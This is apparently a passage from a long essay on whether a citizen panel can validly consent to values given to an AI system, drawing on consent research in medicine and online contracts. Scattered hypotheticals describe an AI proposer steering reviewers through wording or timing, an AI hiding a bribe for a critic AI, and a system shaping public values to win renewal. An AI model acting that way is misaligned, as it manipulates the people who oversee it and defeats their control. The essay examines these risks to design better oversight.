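Even a proposer that followed this rule would have to explain its draft, and the explanation could decide the vote. The AI researcher Ramana Kumar describes the general problem in *Consent across power differentials* (2024). Someone who wants to respect another person's wishes needs some indication of them, such as a signature or a spoken yes. But anyone with enough power over that person can manipulate every such indication, even inadvertently.

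Kumar describes a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in any situation the babysitter might create. The babysitter may love the child and want the child to choose, but by creating the situation, the babysitter has already determined the choice. Kumar leaves out selfish or malicious motives because the problem remains without them.

The proposer could easily end up in the babysitter's position. Suppose it has two ways of describing clause C, equally accurate as far as anyone can tell, and predicts that 70 percent of the panel will approve after reading one and 40 percent after reading the other. It has to choose a wording, and it can predict how that choice will affect the vote. Asking the reviewers how they would like the clause described, as Shah's approach recommends, may raise the same problem, because the proposer has to word that question too.

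The organisers could at least detect this by giving each half of the panel a different description. If one half approved clause C and the other rejected it, the reviewers were probably responding more to the wording than to the clause. One commenter on Kumar's post suggests that the stronger party should avoid learning much about the weaker one, as good parents leave their children some privacy. A proposer that knew nothing about the individual reviewers would find it harder to steer them, though it would probably still know a lot about people in general.

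Another commenter compares the problem to that of powerful people who sincerely don't want flattery, but whose flatterers learn to hide it.

Kumar doubts that informing people once and getting their agreement is enough, since they also need to be able to change their minds and discover things they couldn't have anticipated. Perhaps the only real solution is to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, but Kumar isn't sure what that would look like. Kumar also considers whether wishes are too indefinite to be what we should respect.

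### When manipulation invalidates consent

By the standards of research ethics, this kind of influence would not usually count against a vote. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, argue that a decision is involuntary only if it results from influence that is external, intentional and illegitimate. A doctor who threatens to stop treating a patient unless she joins his study exerts that kind of influence. A wife who threatens to leave her husband unless he joins a study of treatments for drinking does not, because spouses are generally free to leave. Poverty doesn't normally make consent involuntary either, because nobody is using it deliberately to get the patient's agreement. Appelbaum and colleagues point out that if it did, poor people could not make decisions about research.

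On this account, the panel's vote is voluntary if the proposer picks the clearer description of clause C and foresees, but does not intend, that this will win the panel's approval. That may be the right answer if the question is whether the proposer has wronged the reviewers. But it doesn't help a citizen who wants to know whether the panel would have rejected a bad draft. The proposer's intent makes no difference to her question, so even a voluntary vote can be worthless to her as evidence.

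Some bioethicists think consent can be valid even when it is obtained by deliberate manipulation. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, describe Dr Khan, who is having trouble finding patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague advises him to put on his white coat, make patients wait and ask them to enroll from behind his desk, because patients don't like saying no to doctors. Mandava and Millum think this would be wrong, but that the patients' consent could still be valid because they would know what they were agreeing to and could reasonably refuse. Of the kinds of manipulation they discuss, they think only deception about facts relevant to the decision invalidates consent.

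Kiener's *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) sets a stricter standard for valid consent. He imagines Alan, who tells the public they have a duty to volunteer for medical research but has never volunteered himself. An investigator with a grudge arranges to appear with him on live television and asks him on air to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what is going on and is good at dodging questions, but he agrees. Kiener thinks his consent is invalid because the investigator could not justify to Alan getting it this way. Mandava and Millum's account seems to imply that it is valid, since Alan knew the facts and could have said no.

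Kiener's test seems to suit the panel better. Suppose a proposer that manages a country's budget schedules the vote on clause C for an hour before a spending deadline. The reviewers might know all about the deadline and still be free to vote no, but the proposer would find it hard to justify the timing to them.

Kiener does accept some hidden influence. A patient called Betty refuses to believe that she has early cervical cancer, partly out of racial prejudice against her black doctor. The staff arrange for a white nurse from her religious community to tell her to take the medical evidence seriously. She does, and then decides for herself to have the operation. Kiener counts her consent as valid because the nurse's influence only got her to look at the evidence, and the evidence persuaded her. A proposer could not defend a similar trick with clause C, because the reviewers would have no comparable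 evidence to look at.

Trust is another source of pressure. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* found that participants knew joining a proposed genetic study was voluntary, but many still felt some pressure to join. Ninety-nine percent reported high trust in the researchers, and half felt a social duty to take part. If trust made consent less voluntary, researchers would weaken consent by becoming more trustworthy. Mandava and Millum avoid this result by treating trust as a legitimate shortcut when it is warranted. For example, people in a Ghanaian district could reasonably rely on a local research centre whose earlier work had improved their health. But a new researcher who used the centre's name to recruit them for a study of no benefit to them would be manipulating them.

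Researchers who recruit for trials still disagree about how much deliberate influence is acceptable. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al, Hey and colleagues, 2023) discusses a trial of ways to help pregnant women stop smoking. The trial's website warned visitors that they might miss out on eight free counselling sessions by not enrolling, which relies on people minding a loss more than a missed gain. This and similar techniques increased enrolment nearly threefold. Al and colleagues suggest that the kinds of influence people routinely meet in daily life and find uncontroversial may be acceptable. Researchers should disclose them to the ethics committee.

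Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, objects that this would reduce research ethics to the ethics of the marketplace. He says that about 30 percent of people refuse to take part across a broad range of research, and he worries when researchers report few or no refusals. Al, Brehaut and Weijer (2023) reply in *Response to Merz* that rejecting all such influences is neither helpful nor sustainable.

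The daily-life standard would be a poor safeguard against a capable proposer, because someone who can predict how each listener will respond may be able to influence them greatly with ordinary phrases. Merz's warning sign, a panel that approves every draft, is more useful. Such a panel may have seen only good drafts, but the organisers should at least check whether it ever rejects a bad one. A manipulative proposer could still defeat this check by making sure that the panel occasionally refused something unimportant.

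### What an empty vote might still do

Someone could accept all of this and still want a vote, because the procedure might be useful even if the reviewers' judgment is not. Requiring approval could force the proposer to publish its draft, give critics a chance to object, delay adoption and make somebody responsible for the result.

Publication is probably the most useful of these. If the proposer has to publish clause B, one outsider with a calculator can work out its long-run effect, even if the whole panel misses it. Outsiders would understand clause C no better than the panel does, but they could ask why the draft needs it. Publication doesn't require a vote, though a panel with the power to delay the draft may make it harder for a developer to avoid publishing it.

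Critics might also do better with help. One commenter on Armstrong's argument proposed that a second AI make the best possible case against a plan to a different human judge. If the two judges reached very different opinions, people would know that something strange had happened to at least one of them. The commenter also wondered whether the first AI could hide a bribe for the second in the plan. With clause C, the judges might disagree because neither understood the clause, but that would at least be a reason not to adopt it yet.

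Delay helps only if people can learn something in the meantime. Six months might be enough for economists to check some of the forecasts behind clause B, but probably not for anyone to learn the concept that clause C requires. Kumar's point about changing one's mind suggests that a delay would be more useful after the vote, while the system runs on a small scale and people can still stop it.

The argument from responsibility is much weaker. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) similarly questions the assumption in American policy that accountability is preserved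 if a person reviews the output. If clause C turned out badly, the developer could say that a hundred citizens had approved it, and they could reply that nobody had expected them to understand it.

Green would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The justification would then need democratic approval. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to show how often the panel rejects bad drafts before relying on the panel's vote. It could perhaps do this for clause A, but for clause C it would have to admit that it didn't know, and most voters would understand that admission.

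### False legitimacy

An empty vote could do harm if people take it seriously. Suppose the public thinks the panel rejects 80 percent of bad drafts, when it rejects only 10 percent. People will then be 83 percent confident in an approved draft when they should be only 51 percent confident. They may see less need for independent audits, limits on what the system can do, or a date on which clause C expires.

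Research ethicists do not treat a signed consent form as proof that a study is ethical. *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations* describes the form as usually necessary but never sufficient. People might be less cautious about a panel's vote to approve an AI's values, especially if the developer had presented the vote as the public's agreement.

*Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes a long tradition of legal criticism along these lines. Critical legal theorists argued that when the law treats an agreement as consent, it can hide the inequality between the parties and make an unjust arrangement look like the weaker party's choice. Levinson and Pozen find that when meaningful consent becomes hard to obtain, perhaps the most common response is to lower the standard for consent. For instance, a customer can enter a contract by clicking a box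 without knowing the terms.

They also explain that one might accept poor consent because it may still reflect people's interests to some extent, and because getting better consent may be too burdensome. The American criminal justice system, for example, could not function as it does now without plea bargains, even though some defendants have little choice. Neither reason fits the panel very well. A customer who clicks the box knows roughly what she is buying, while the panel cannot understand the clause it is approving. And the proposer could leave clause C out of the draft without disrupting any institution.

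Levinson and Pozen think the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent is mainly a means to another end and keeps failing to achieve it. If the panel exists to keep bad values out, a 90 percent approval rate for bad drafts is a failure, and the organisers should put their effort into other safeguards. If it exists because people should have a say in what governs them, other safeguards cannot replace it, but a vote that would have gone the same way for any draft gives them little say.

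Whether to drop the vote also depends on the alternative, as Levinson and Pozen say of abandoning consent generally. If a company would otherwise install clause C without telling anyone, even an empty vote would be an improvement, because it would make the draft public. If the law already required publication, a trial period and strict limits on the system, the vote would add little and might lead people to relax the other requirements. The organisers could reduce that danger by calling the event a public hearing and announcing that the panel could not judge clause C, though a developer that wanted the panel mainly for the appearance of consent would presumably object.

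## Whether anyone can consent to values they cannot imagine holding

The four views first disagree about whether people can consent to something they cannot imagine. Philosophers and doctors have debated this question over choices that change what a person cares about, such as having a first child, converting to a religion or taking a psychedelic drug for depression. If people can consent to those, perhaps reviewers can consent to clause C.

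### Becoming a vampire

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but you would also be undead. Modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already changed, and they tell you it is amazing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what it is like, which she could not have learned beforehand, and also changes her core preferences or goals. A first taste of Vegemite probably does only the first. Becoming a vampire does both, since someone who loves sunbathing now would find it repugnant afterwards.

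The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to assign each outcome a value, multiply each value by the outcome's probability and add up the results. An even bet that wins $105 or loses $100 is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, so it is better than not betting. But someone who has never been a vampire has no value to assign to being one.

Suppose a woman who cannot imagine being a vampire still gets an estimate of how she would rate that life, perhaps by asking her friends. Today she rates a human life at 40 and a vampire's life at −50, because drinking blood disgusts her. After the change she would rate the vampire's life at 80 and her old one at 10. She should stay human by her present values but become a vampire by her later ones. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should rest only on the preferences a person has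 beforehand.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would count both her present and her later values. In a simplified version of his proposal, the present ones get a weight of *w* and the later ones 1 − *w*. If she stays human, she keeps her present values and the score is 40. If she changes, it is −50*w* + 80(1 − *w*), which is higher than 40 only if *w* is below about 0.31. This lets her compare the two options, but she still has to choose *w*. She also has to assume that her human and vampire selves measure value on the same scale, and Paul doubts that people can make such comparisons.

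A review of Paul's *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that hardly anyone consciously chooses by calculating expected values. That is true, but people who choose less formally still have to know roughly how good their options are. Other critics say people often can know this. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood.

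The gloss on clause C might help reviewers in the same way, though not in the cases where it is wrong.

### Patients who know the facts

Some medical decisions have the same structure as the vampire's. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) describes a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons explain in depth how removing the cancer and rebuilding the area with skin and fat from the forearm will affect eating, drinking and speaking. The patient is satisfied with the explanation and has the operation. Six months later the patient is miserable and resents the operation. The patient agrees that the surgeons gave proper warning, but struggles to say what is wrong.

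Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think such cases put doctors in a dilemma. If a doctor treats the decision as ordinary, some amount of information ought to be enough for informed consent, but no amount is. If she treats it as transformative, she has to accept that the patient can't weigh the options as informed consent requires, and she has no basis for deciding what to disclose. They don't think experimental drugs raise the same problem, because a doctor running a trial can name the possible harms, such as anaphylaxis or death, and lacks only their probabilities.

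A BMJ blog post argues the opposite, that informed consent has never required people to know who they will become. This seems right for the cancer patient. The alternative was a painful death, and Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon themselves think a doctor would have had little trouble finding out whether the patient wanted the surgery. The argument is less convincing for another of their patients, a 22-year-old who wanted a nose operation to "look normal again", because how it would feel to live with the new nose was most of the reason for having it. The operation succeeded, but the patient regretted it and said it "wasn't what I expected it to be like".

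### Psychedelic therapy

Psychedelic therapy is a harder case, because it may work partly by changing the patient's outlook. The patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, with a therapist's support. Smith and Sisti (2021), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, propose "enhanced consent", a longer conversation than psychiatrists usually have about a medicine. The therapist would warn patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, that they may become more spiritual even if they are not spiritual now, and that their families may see them as different. The therapist would then ask, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?"

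An atheist might answer no because she assumes, perhaps wrongly, that she wouldn't take a meeting with God seriously. *Navigating groundlessness* (2025), an interview study of people whose worldview a psychedelic had shaken, cites a survey of people who had taken DMT, another psychedelic. Half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were. The survey relied on people's memories, so it is weak evidence about how often the drug does this. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* describes two studies that followed people over time, one within a placebo-controlled trial, and these also found a shift away from physicalism, the belief that everything is physical.

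*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 89 healthy volunteers in a more recent trial, who were randomly assigned to receive 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin or a placebo. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers rated how much fifty of their attitudes had changed since the session, from −2 (a strong decrease) to +2 (a strong increase). The average rating was 0.49 for the low dose, 0.47 for the high dose and 0.10 for the placebo. Self-acceptance rose by about 0.6 in both psilocybin groups and 0.1 in the placebo group. Religiousness hardly changed, and a standard personality test found no differences between the groups.

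The real changes may be smaller than volunteers report. Most could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and people who expect it to change their values may report that it did. Volunteers on psilocybin said they had become more concerned for others, but researchers who measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the session found no significant difference between the groups.

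Therapists can therefore give patients only rough figures. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (2024) recommends that consent forms mention possible changes in personality and worldview, but notes that the risks are hard to state. *Psilocybin and ayahuasca in treatment-resistant depression*, a review from September 2026, reports continuing disagreement about whether personality changes last. It also leaves open whether patients who have never taken a psychedelic can give adequate consent.

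Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that enhanced consent serves only one of the two purposes of informed consent. A patient who has heard the warnings can authorize the treatment, so the therapist doesn't wrong her by giving it. But doctors are also supposed to help patients choose treatments that fit their values, and Jacobs thinks this is impossible if the treatment may replace those values. He mentions a trial of psilocybin for smokers who had tried to quit an average of seven times. Those who quit after the treatment often said that quitting was one of its least important effects.

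Smith and Sisti anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that people validly consent to marriages, jobs and house moves that they can't fully imagine. Jacobs answers that these don't involve a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable person. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, adds that relationships develop gradually and people can leave a job, whereas a single psychedelic session can change someone irreversibly.

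Villiger still thinks many patients can give informed consent, even by Jacobs's standard, because they know how bad their present condition is. A severely depressed patient doesn't have to imagine a psychedelic experience to know that she wants to stop being depressed. She can also learn that in one pooled analysis 57 percent of patients responded to treatment and 45 percent went into remission. At each of two research centres, 0.9 percent of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions. These figures come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, so they may not hold in ordinary clinics.

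Villiger contrasts this patient with Paul's example of a blind saxophonist, who has built a good life around sound and touch and is considering an operation that would let him see. He isn't trying to escape his present outlook, and the operation might destroy much of what he values.

The smokers fall between the two. Villiger doubts that most of them could give informed consent, and takes their low ranking of quitting as a sign that smoking had not made their lives very bad. But they gave that ranking after taking the drug, when their values might already have changed. Their seven attempts to quit are probably better evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

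Villiger's argument gives little support to clause C, because nobody is suffering from the lack of what the clause protects. Reviewers who are fairly content with how the country is run are more like the saxophonist than the depressed patient.

### Choosing without knowing

Someone considering a transformative choice can ask people who have already made it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what it is like. Looking into the box seems quite rational. Paul replies that a major life decision should express the chooser's own sense of what her future would be like, which other people's ratings can't provide.

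A patient may reasonably care less about this than about getting well. But she also needs to know whether she resembles the people whose reports she relies on. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. The philosopher Sarah Moss would say that a woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half.

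Former patients can remember what they were like before treatment, and Paul's vampires used to be human, so both can describe the change from experience. No human can do this for Clause C. An AI system that had acted on the value could describe what it did, but not what it is like for a person to come to care about that value. Even if the panel trusted the proposer's moral judgment, it would still lack the kind of report that patients get from one another.

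Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. You can know whether you want to find out what being a vampire is like and who you would become, even if you may not know whether you would like it. This works better for trying a strange fruit than for having a child, because a parent should have some concern for the child as well as curiosity. It also doesn't help someone choose between two transformations, since both would satisfy her curiosity. A panel that adopted clause C out of curiosity would be treating the public much as a merely curious parent treats a child. The panel probably wouldn't satisfy its curiosity either, since watching the system wouldn't reveal the value.

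Agnes Callard has a more promising account of how people act on values they don't yet grasp. Someone takes up wine tasting because she suspects that good wine has something she can't yet appreciate. She can't say what it is, but she isn't being irrational. Callard calls her reason proleptic, which means it is provisional and aims at a good she understands only dimly and indirectly. Callard thinks parenthood is often like this too, because people may spend years thinking and learning about it before they decide to have a child.

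Callard's account would support studying the value behind clause C, but it gives much less support to enacting the clause. The wine taster learns a little at each tasting and can stop if she decides that learning to appreciate wine isn't worthwhile. The reviewers would ratify the clause before they had learned anything about the value, and they might have no way to stop afterwards.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can make transformative choices rationally, but thought they could make them reasonably by taking smaller steps that they can reverse. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. Similarly, a panel could try clause C in one small town before adopting it.

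### Being glad afterwards

Perhaps later approval could make up for the missing understanding. The panel might adopt clause C now and ask people in thirty years whether they are glad it did.

If a change gives people new values, those values can lead them to approve of it. Jacobs observes that a regret rate of zero among people who have become vampires is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. He quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare psychoanalysis to religious conversion. Someone may expect to go back to her old self if she dislikes the new one, but after a conversion "one doesn't want to be any different".

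Parents of a deaf child face a real version of this problem when they decide whether to give the child a cochlear implant, usually before the child is three. The child may grow up in a hearing community with the implant or a deaf one without it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each offers goods the other can't. If the child would grow up to be glad of either decision, the parents can't use that gladness to tell which is better.

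Later approval also seems to come from the wrong person. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. The young man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The rich man he becomes may be delighted to have kept the money, but it would be odd to treat his delight as the young man's permission.

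Even so, later approval is sometimes good evidence that a change was beneficial. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18 percent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said for the worse. Since the drug doesn't make everyone approve of its effects, the approval of those who do is some evidence that they benefited.

People's later approval of a change carries more weight when they judge the result by something they wanted beforehand, such as remission from depression. Villiger also cites in favour of psychedelic treatment that, on average, 76 percent of participants in several studies later rated their psychedelic experiences among the most meaningful of their lives. This is weaker evidence of benefit, because the drug may have changed what they find meaningful.

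People living under clause C could likewise judge whether they were healthier or freer than before by the standards they already had. But the clause protects something else, which those standards don't cover. They would need new standards to approve of that part, and their approval would then raise the same doubt as the vampires' approval.

### Clause C would change the AI first

Ratification differs from all these cases in who changes. A patient who takes psilocybin may come to hold new values, but a panel that ratifies clause C gives new values to an AI system while the reviewers keep their own. Their choice is more like letting vampires run the water company than like becoming a vampire. Customers would want to know whether the vampires would keep the water clean and what they would charge, and they could find this out without knowing what it is like to want blood.

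A reviewer's inability to imagine holding a value doesn't by itself prevent her from consenting to a system that acts on it. People can accept living under judges whose religious convictions they can't imagine sharing, partly because the law limits what a judge may do. The more serious problem with clause C is that the reviewers don't know what it would lead the system to do. Firm limits on the system would help with that more than a better imagination would, as with consent to a surprise. A strict theorist could still object that the panel would be approving the limits and not the value.

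People's values might change later, however, because a system that ran much of public administration would influence what schools taught and which kinds of work paid well. Children who grew up under clause C might come to care about something like the value it protects, and approve of the clause for that reason. They could not easily tell whether they had discovered something worthwhile or the system had moulded them to approve. If the clause lapsed unless a new panel renewed it, the system might even have a reason to mould them. The first panel's consent would not cover such influence unless the proposer had disclosed it.

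No experiment can settle the part of this dispute that is about what consent is for. If consent only has to authorize an action, the panel might be able to authorize what the system does under clause C, within strict limits. But if consent must also ensure that the system's values fit the reviewers' own, the panel can't give it without knowing what the value is.

An experiment could test whether people could learn the value, which depends on how wide the conceptual gap that worries Conitzer is. Volunteers could study the value with its proposer for a year and then judge new cases separately. If their answers matched one another's and those the proposer had sealed in advance, they would probably have learned something definite.

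The organisers could test whether the first group's approval meant anything by having the proposer teach a second group a conflicting value with equal skill and enthusiasm. Nobody would need to know in advance which value was better. If both groups were equally glad of what they had learned, the teaching probably caused their gladness. If the first group embraced its value and the second rejected the other one, the panel would have some evidence for clause C and could, for the first time, question people who knew what it was like to care about it.

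## How much people understand of the medical and online agreements they accept

Dougherty raises the worry that if most patients misunderstand what they sign, the strict view's requirement of understanding would mean that malpractice is widespread. If no feasible reform could make patients understand, the strict view would also rule out valuable treatment and research. Since the 1980s, researchers have collected evidence on whether patients understand and whether reforms could help them, mostly by questioning people who had joined clinical trials.

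### What people in trials know

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. In about a quarter of the groups, the people questioned were parents or guardians. The table gives the estimated share who understood each element of consent.

| Element of consent | Share who understood (95% confidence interval) |
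|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% (70.6–80.3) |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% (68.8–79.8) |
| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% (67.9–80.5) |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% (65.0–81.3) |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% (63.5–75.1) |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% (57.4–75.4) |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% (55.3–75.7) |
| Other treatment available if they withdrew | 64.1% (53.7–73.4) |
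| That the study was comparing treatments | 62.9% (45.5–77.5) |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% (43.3–65.0) |
| Placebo | 53.3% (38.4–67.6) |
| Randomization | 52.1% (41.3–62.7) |

In a trial with these figures, at most 52 percent of participants could have understood everything on the list, and probably far fewer did. The strict view requires only substantial understanding, but that presumably includes the main risks, and nearly half of participants couldn't name even one risk. Tam and colleagues also found no improvement in any element over thirty years.

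Going by the figure for voluntariness, about a quarter of participants may fail even Millum and Bromwich's minimal test. The test includes knowing how to refuse, and someone who doesn't realise that she may refuse can hardly know how to. The share who understand that taking part is voluntary varies a lot from place to place. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reports that in one malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 percent of urban participants understood this, but only 21 percent of rural ones did.

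All these numbers are rough. Some researchers questioned participants years after they had signed, so some of the wrong answers came from people who had once known the right one. Multiple-choice questions probably make understanding look higher than it is, since people can guess, and participants did worse on several elements when they had to answer in their own words. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found strong evidence of validity and reliability for only three measuring tools, which did not include the most widely used questionnaire.

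Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) updated the estimates in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, using 117 studies with about 22,000 participants. They report that 67.3 percent understood voluntariness and only 39.4 percent understood randomization. Some of their totals are hard to accept, however, because an overall average should not be lower than the figure for every group of countries. They put understanding of placebos at 4.8 percent overall, but at 24.9 percent in the least developed countries, 43.4 percent in developing countries and 64 percent in developed ones. Their total for randomization has the same problem, so I would rely on the older estimates.

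People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe an Argentine study in which 51.4 percent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 percent scored high when tested. A panel's statement that it understands clause B would therefore be weak evidence that it does.

Patients in ordinary medical care probably understand what they agree to no better than trial participants do. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that they understand less, because doctors may explain a trial more thoroughly than a routine treatment. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compares trial participants with patients in routine care at the same cancer centre. In each group, 20 percent could not correctly name their own diagnosis.

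### Knowing what "random" means

Some of the people who gave wrong answers had understood the explanation but did not think it applied to them. This is how the therapeutic misconception can persist after a good explanation. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term in 1982. According to *In the Literature* (2017), they meant the mistaken belief that researchers decide on participants' care "solely with their benefit in mind".

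In ordinary care, a psychiatrist chooses a drug for a particular patient and changes the dose if it isn't working. In a randomized trial, the patient gets a randomly assigned drug, her doctor may not know which one, and the protocol may restrict changes to the dose. These rules make the results more reliable but take away some of the personal attention that patients expect.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report on a lecture Appelbaum gave in 2021, describes one of his early interviews. A 25-year-old woman with a college education had joined a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained the study's purpose, described the three groups without prompting, and said assignment would be random. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." Asked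 what "random" meant, she correctly described a lottery. She wondered aloud whether this study was using one, and decided it wasn't.

Of 88 participants in psychiatric research, 60 percent did not know that assignment was random, half believed that their dose would be adjusted to their needs, and 44 percent did not recognise that they might get a placebo. In *False hopes and best data*, Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) argued that patients expect the same personal care in a trial that they know from treatment. Later studies found the same misconception among patients with many other conditions, although some researchers had objected that psychiatric patients were a special case. In *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, a later study by Lidz, Appelbaum and others, only 13.5 percent of participants could name any risk or disadvantage that came from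 the research design itself, such as the chance of getting a placebo.

Appelbaum thinks researchers rarely or never mislead people deliberately. But they avoid the word "experiment", and they give trials names like MIRACL and BEST.

The panel could make a similar mistake about clause C. A reviewer might repeat the proposer's warning that the gloss about fairness is wrong in some important cases, and still vote as if the system would protect fairness. Asking her to recite the warning would not reveal this, so the organisers would do better to ask whether the system could do something under clause C that she would consider unfair. If she says no, she has probably made the same mistake about the warning that the woman in the interview made about the lottery.

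### What helps people understand

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomized trials of 54 ways to improve consent. Better forms and longer conversations helped most, while videos and other multimedia produced no significant gain overall. None of the approaches made people less satisfied or less likely to join a study. Quizzes with feedback, which the review also covered, are harder to judge because someone who sees a question twice may have learned the answer without understanding it any better.

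In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better form can help. They randomly gave each of 334 American adults one of three consent forms and asked them to imagine they were patients deciding whether to join a trial of a stroke drug. The first was a 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real trial. The second was a 14-page version with simpler words, shorter sentences and tables of risks. The third was a 3-page version based on a Food and Drug Administration template.

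Readers of the original answered 65.7 percent of fourteen questions correctly, compared with 79.3 percent for the 14-page version and 69.3 percent for the shortest. Only 31.1 percent of those who read the original could identify the drug's most common risk, the question that would have mattered in *Canterbury*, compared with 68.2 percent of those who read the 14-page version. The participants were healthy, could not ask questions and could not look back at the form, so real patients might do better or worse. About 95 percent of participants felt well informed, with little difference between the forms.

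Electronic consent has had mixed but mostly encouraging results. In the twenty studies that *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* compares, people who used a screen understood at least about as much as those who used paper, and in some studies more. The gains may be largest for people who can't read. *Electronic informed consent*, a review of studies within randomized trials, reports that recordings and videos greatly improved nonreaders' understanding and recall.

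Explanation can also reduce the therapeutic misconception. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* reports a trial in which 154 participants went through an ordinary consent procedure for an imaginary study. One group first watched a video about why researchers use placebos and random assignment. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, that group averaged 24.9 and the group without the video averaged 30.9. About half of each group was willing to join the study, so the video did not seem to deter many people.

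So Dougherty's second worry is partly justified. Reforms can raise understanding considerably, but they don't come close to ensuring it. Even with the 14-page form, nearly a third of readers got the most common risk wrong.

### Language models as explainers

Rewriting a consent form takes time, so it is an obvious task for a language model. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 8x22B, a model far weaker than current ones, draft the key information section of consent forms for four clinical trials. Eight evaluators judged the drafts about as accurate and complete as the sections people had written, and easier to understand. But the evaluators were professionals, so the study doesn't show that patients would have learned more from the drafts.

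*AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025) discusses work in which GPT-4 summarised the consent forms of cancer trials. Summaries written in several stages were more accurate and complete than those written in one. Over 80 percent of the people surveyed about one trial said the material had improved their understanding. People judge their own understanding badly, so a test would have been more convincing.

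The main danger of simplifying a consent form is leaving out something important, such as a rare but fatal side effect. A doctor can find the omission by comparing the simplified form with the original, and an economist could check a plain-language version of clause B the same way. But if a model rewrote the gloss on clause C so that a twelve-year-old could follow it, no reviewer could tell whether the new wording described the value more accurately or less accurately than the old.

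A patient can also ask a chatbot questions, and the conversation may influence her in ways that a form would not. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, make this point about social robots, which smile, hesitate or hold a person's gaze. In one experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30 percent longer when it used a script suited to their cultural background. They doubt that telling people about such effects is enough, since someone can know that a robot feels nothing and still respond as if it did. They think the effect is weaker for agents on a screen. Still, an organiser who wants to know what reviewers learned from a friendly chatbot should test them on the clause and ignore how much they liked the conversation.

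### Terms that nobody reads

Patients in trials tend to look at the consent form, but people shopping for software online rarely open the licence agreement. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the agreement, and most of those left before they could have read much of it.

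People do little better when a website shows them the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken about fifteen minutes to read. Ninety-eight percent of them missed a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

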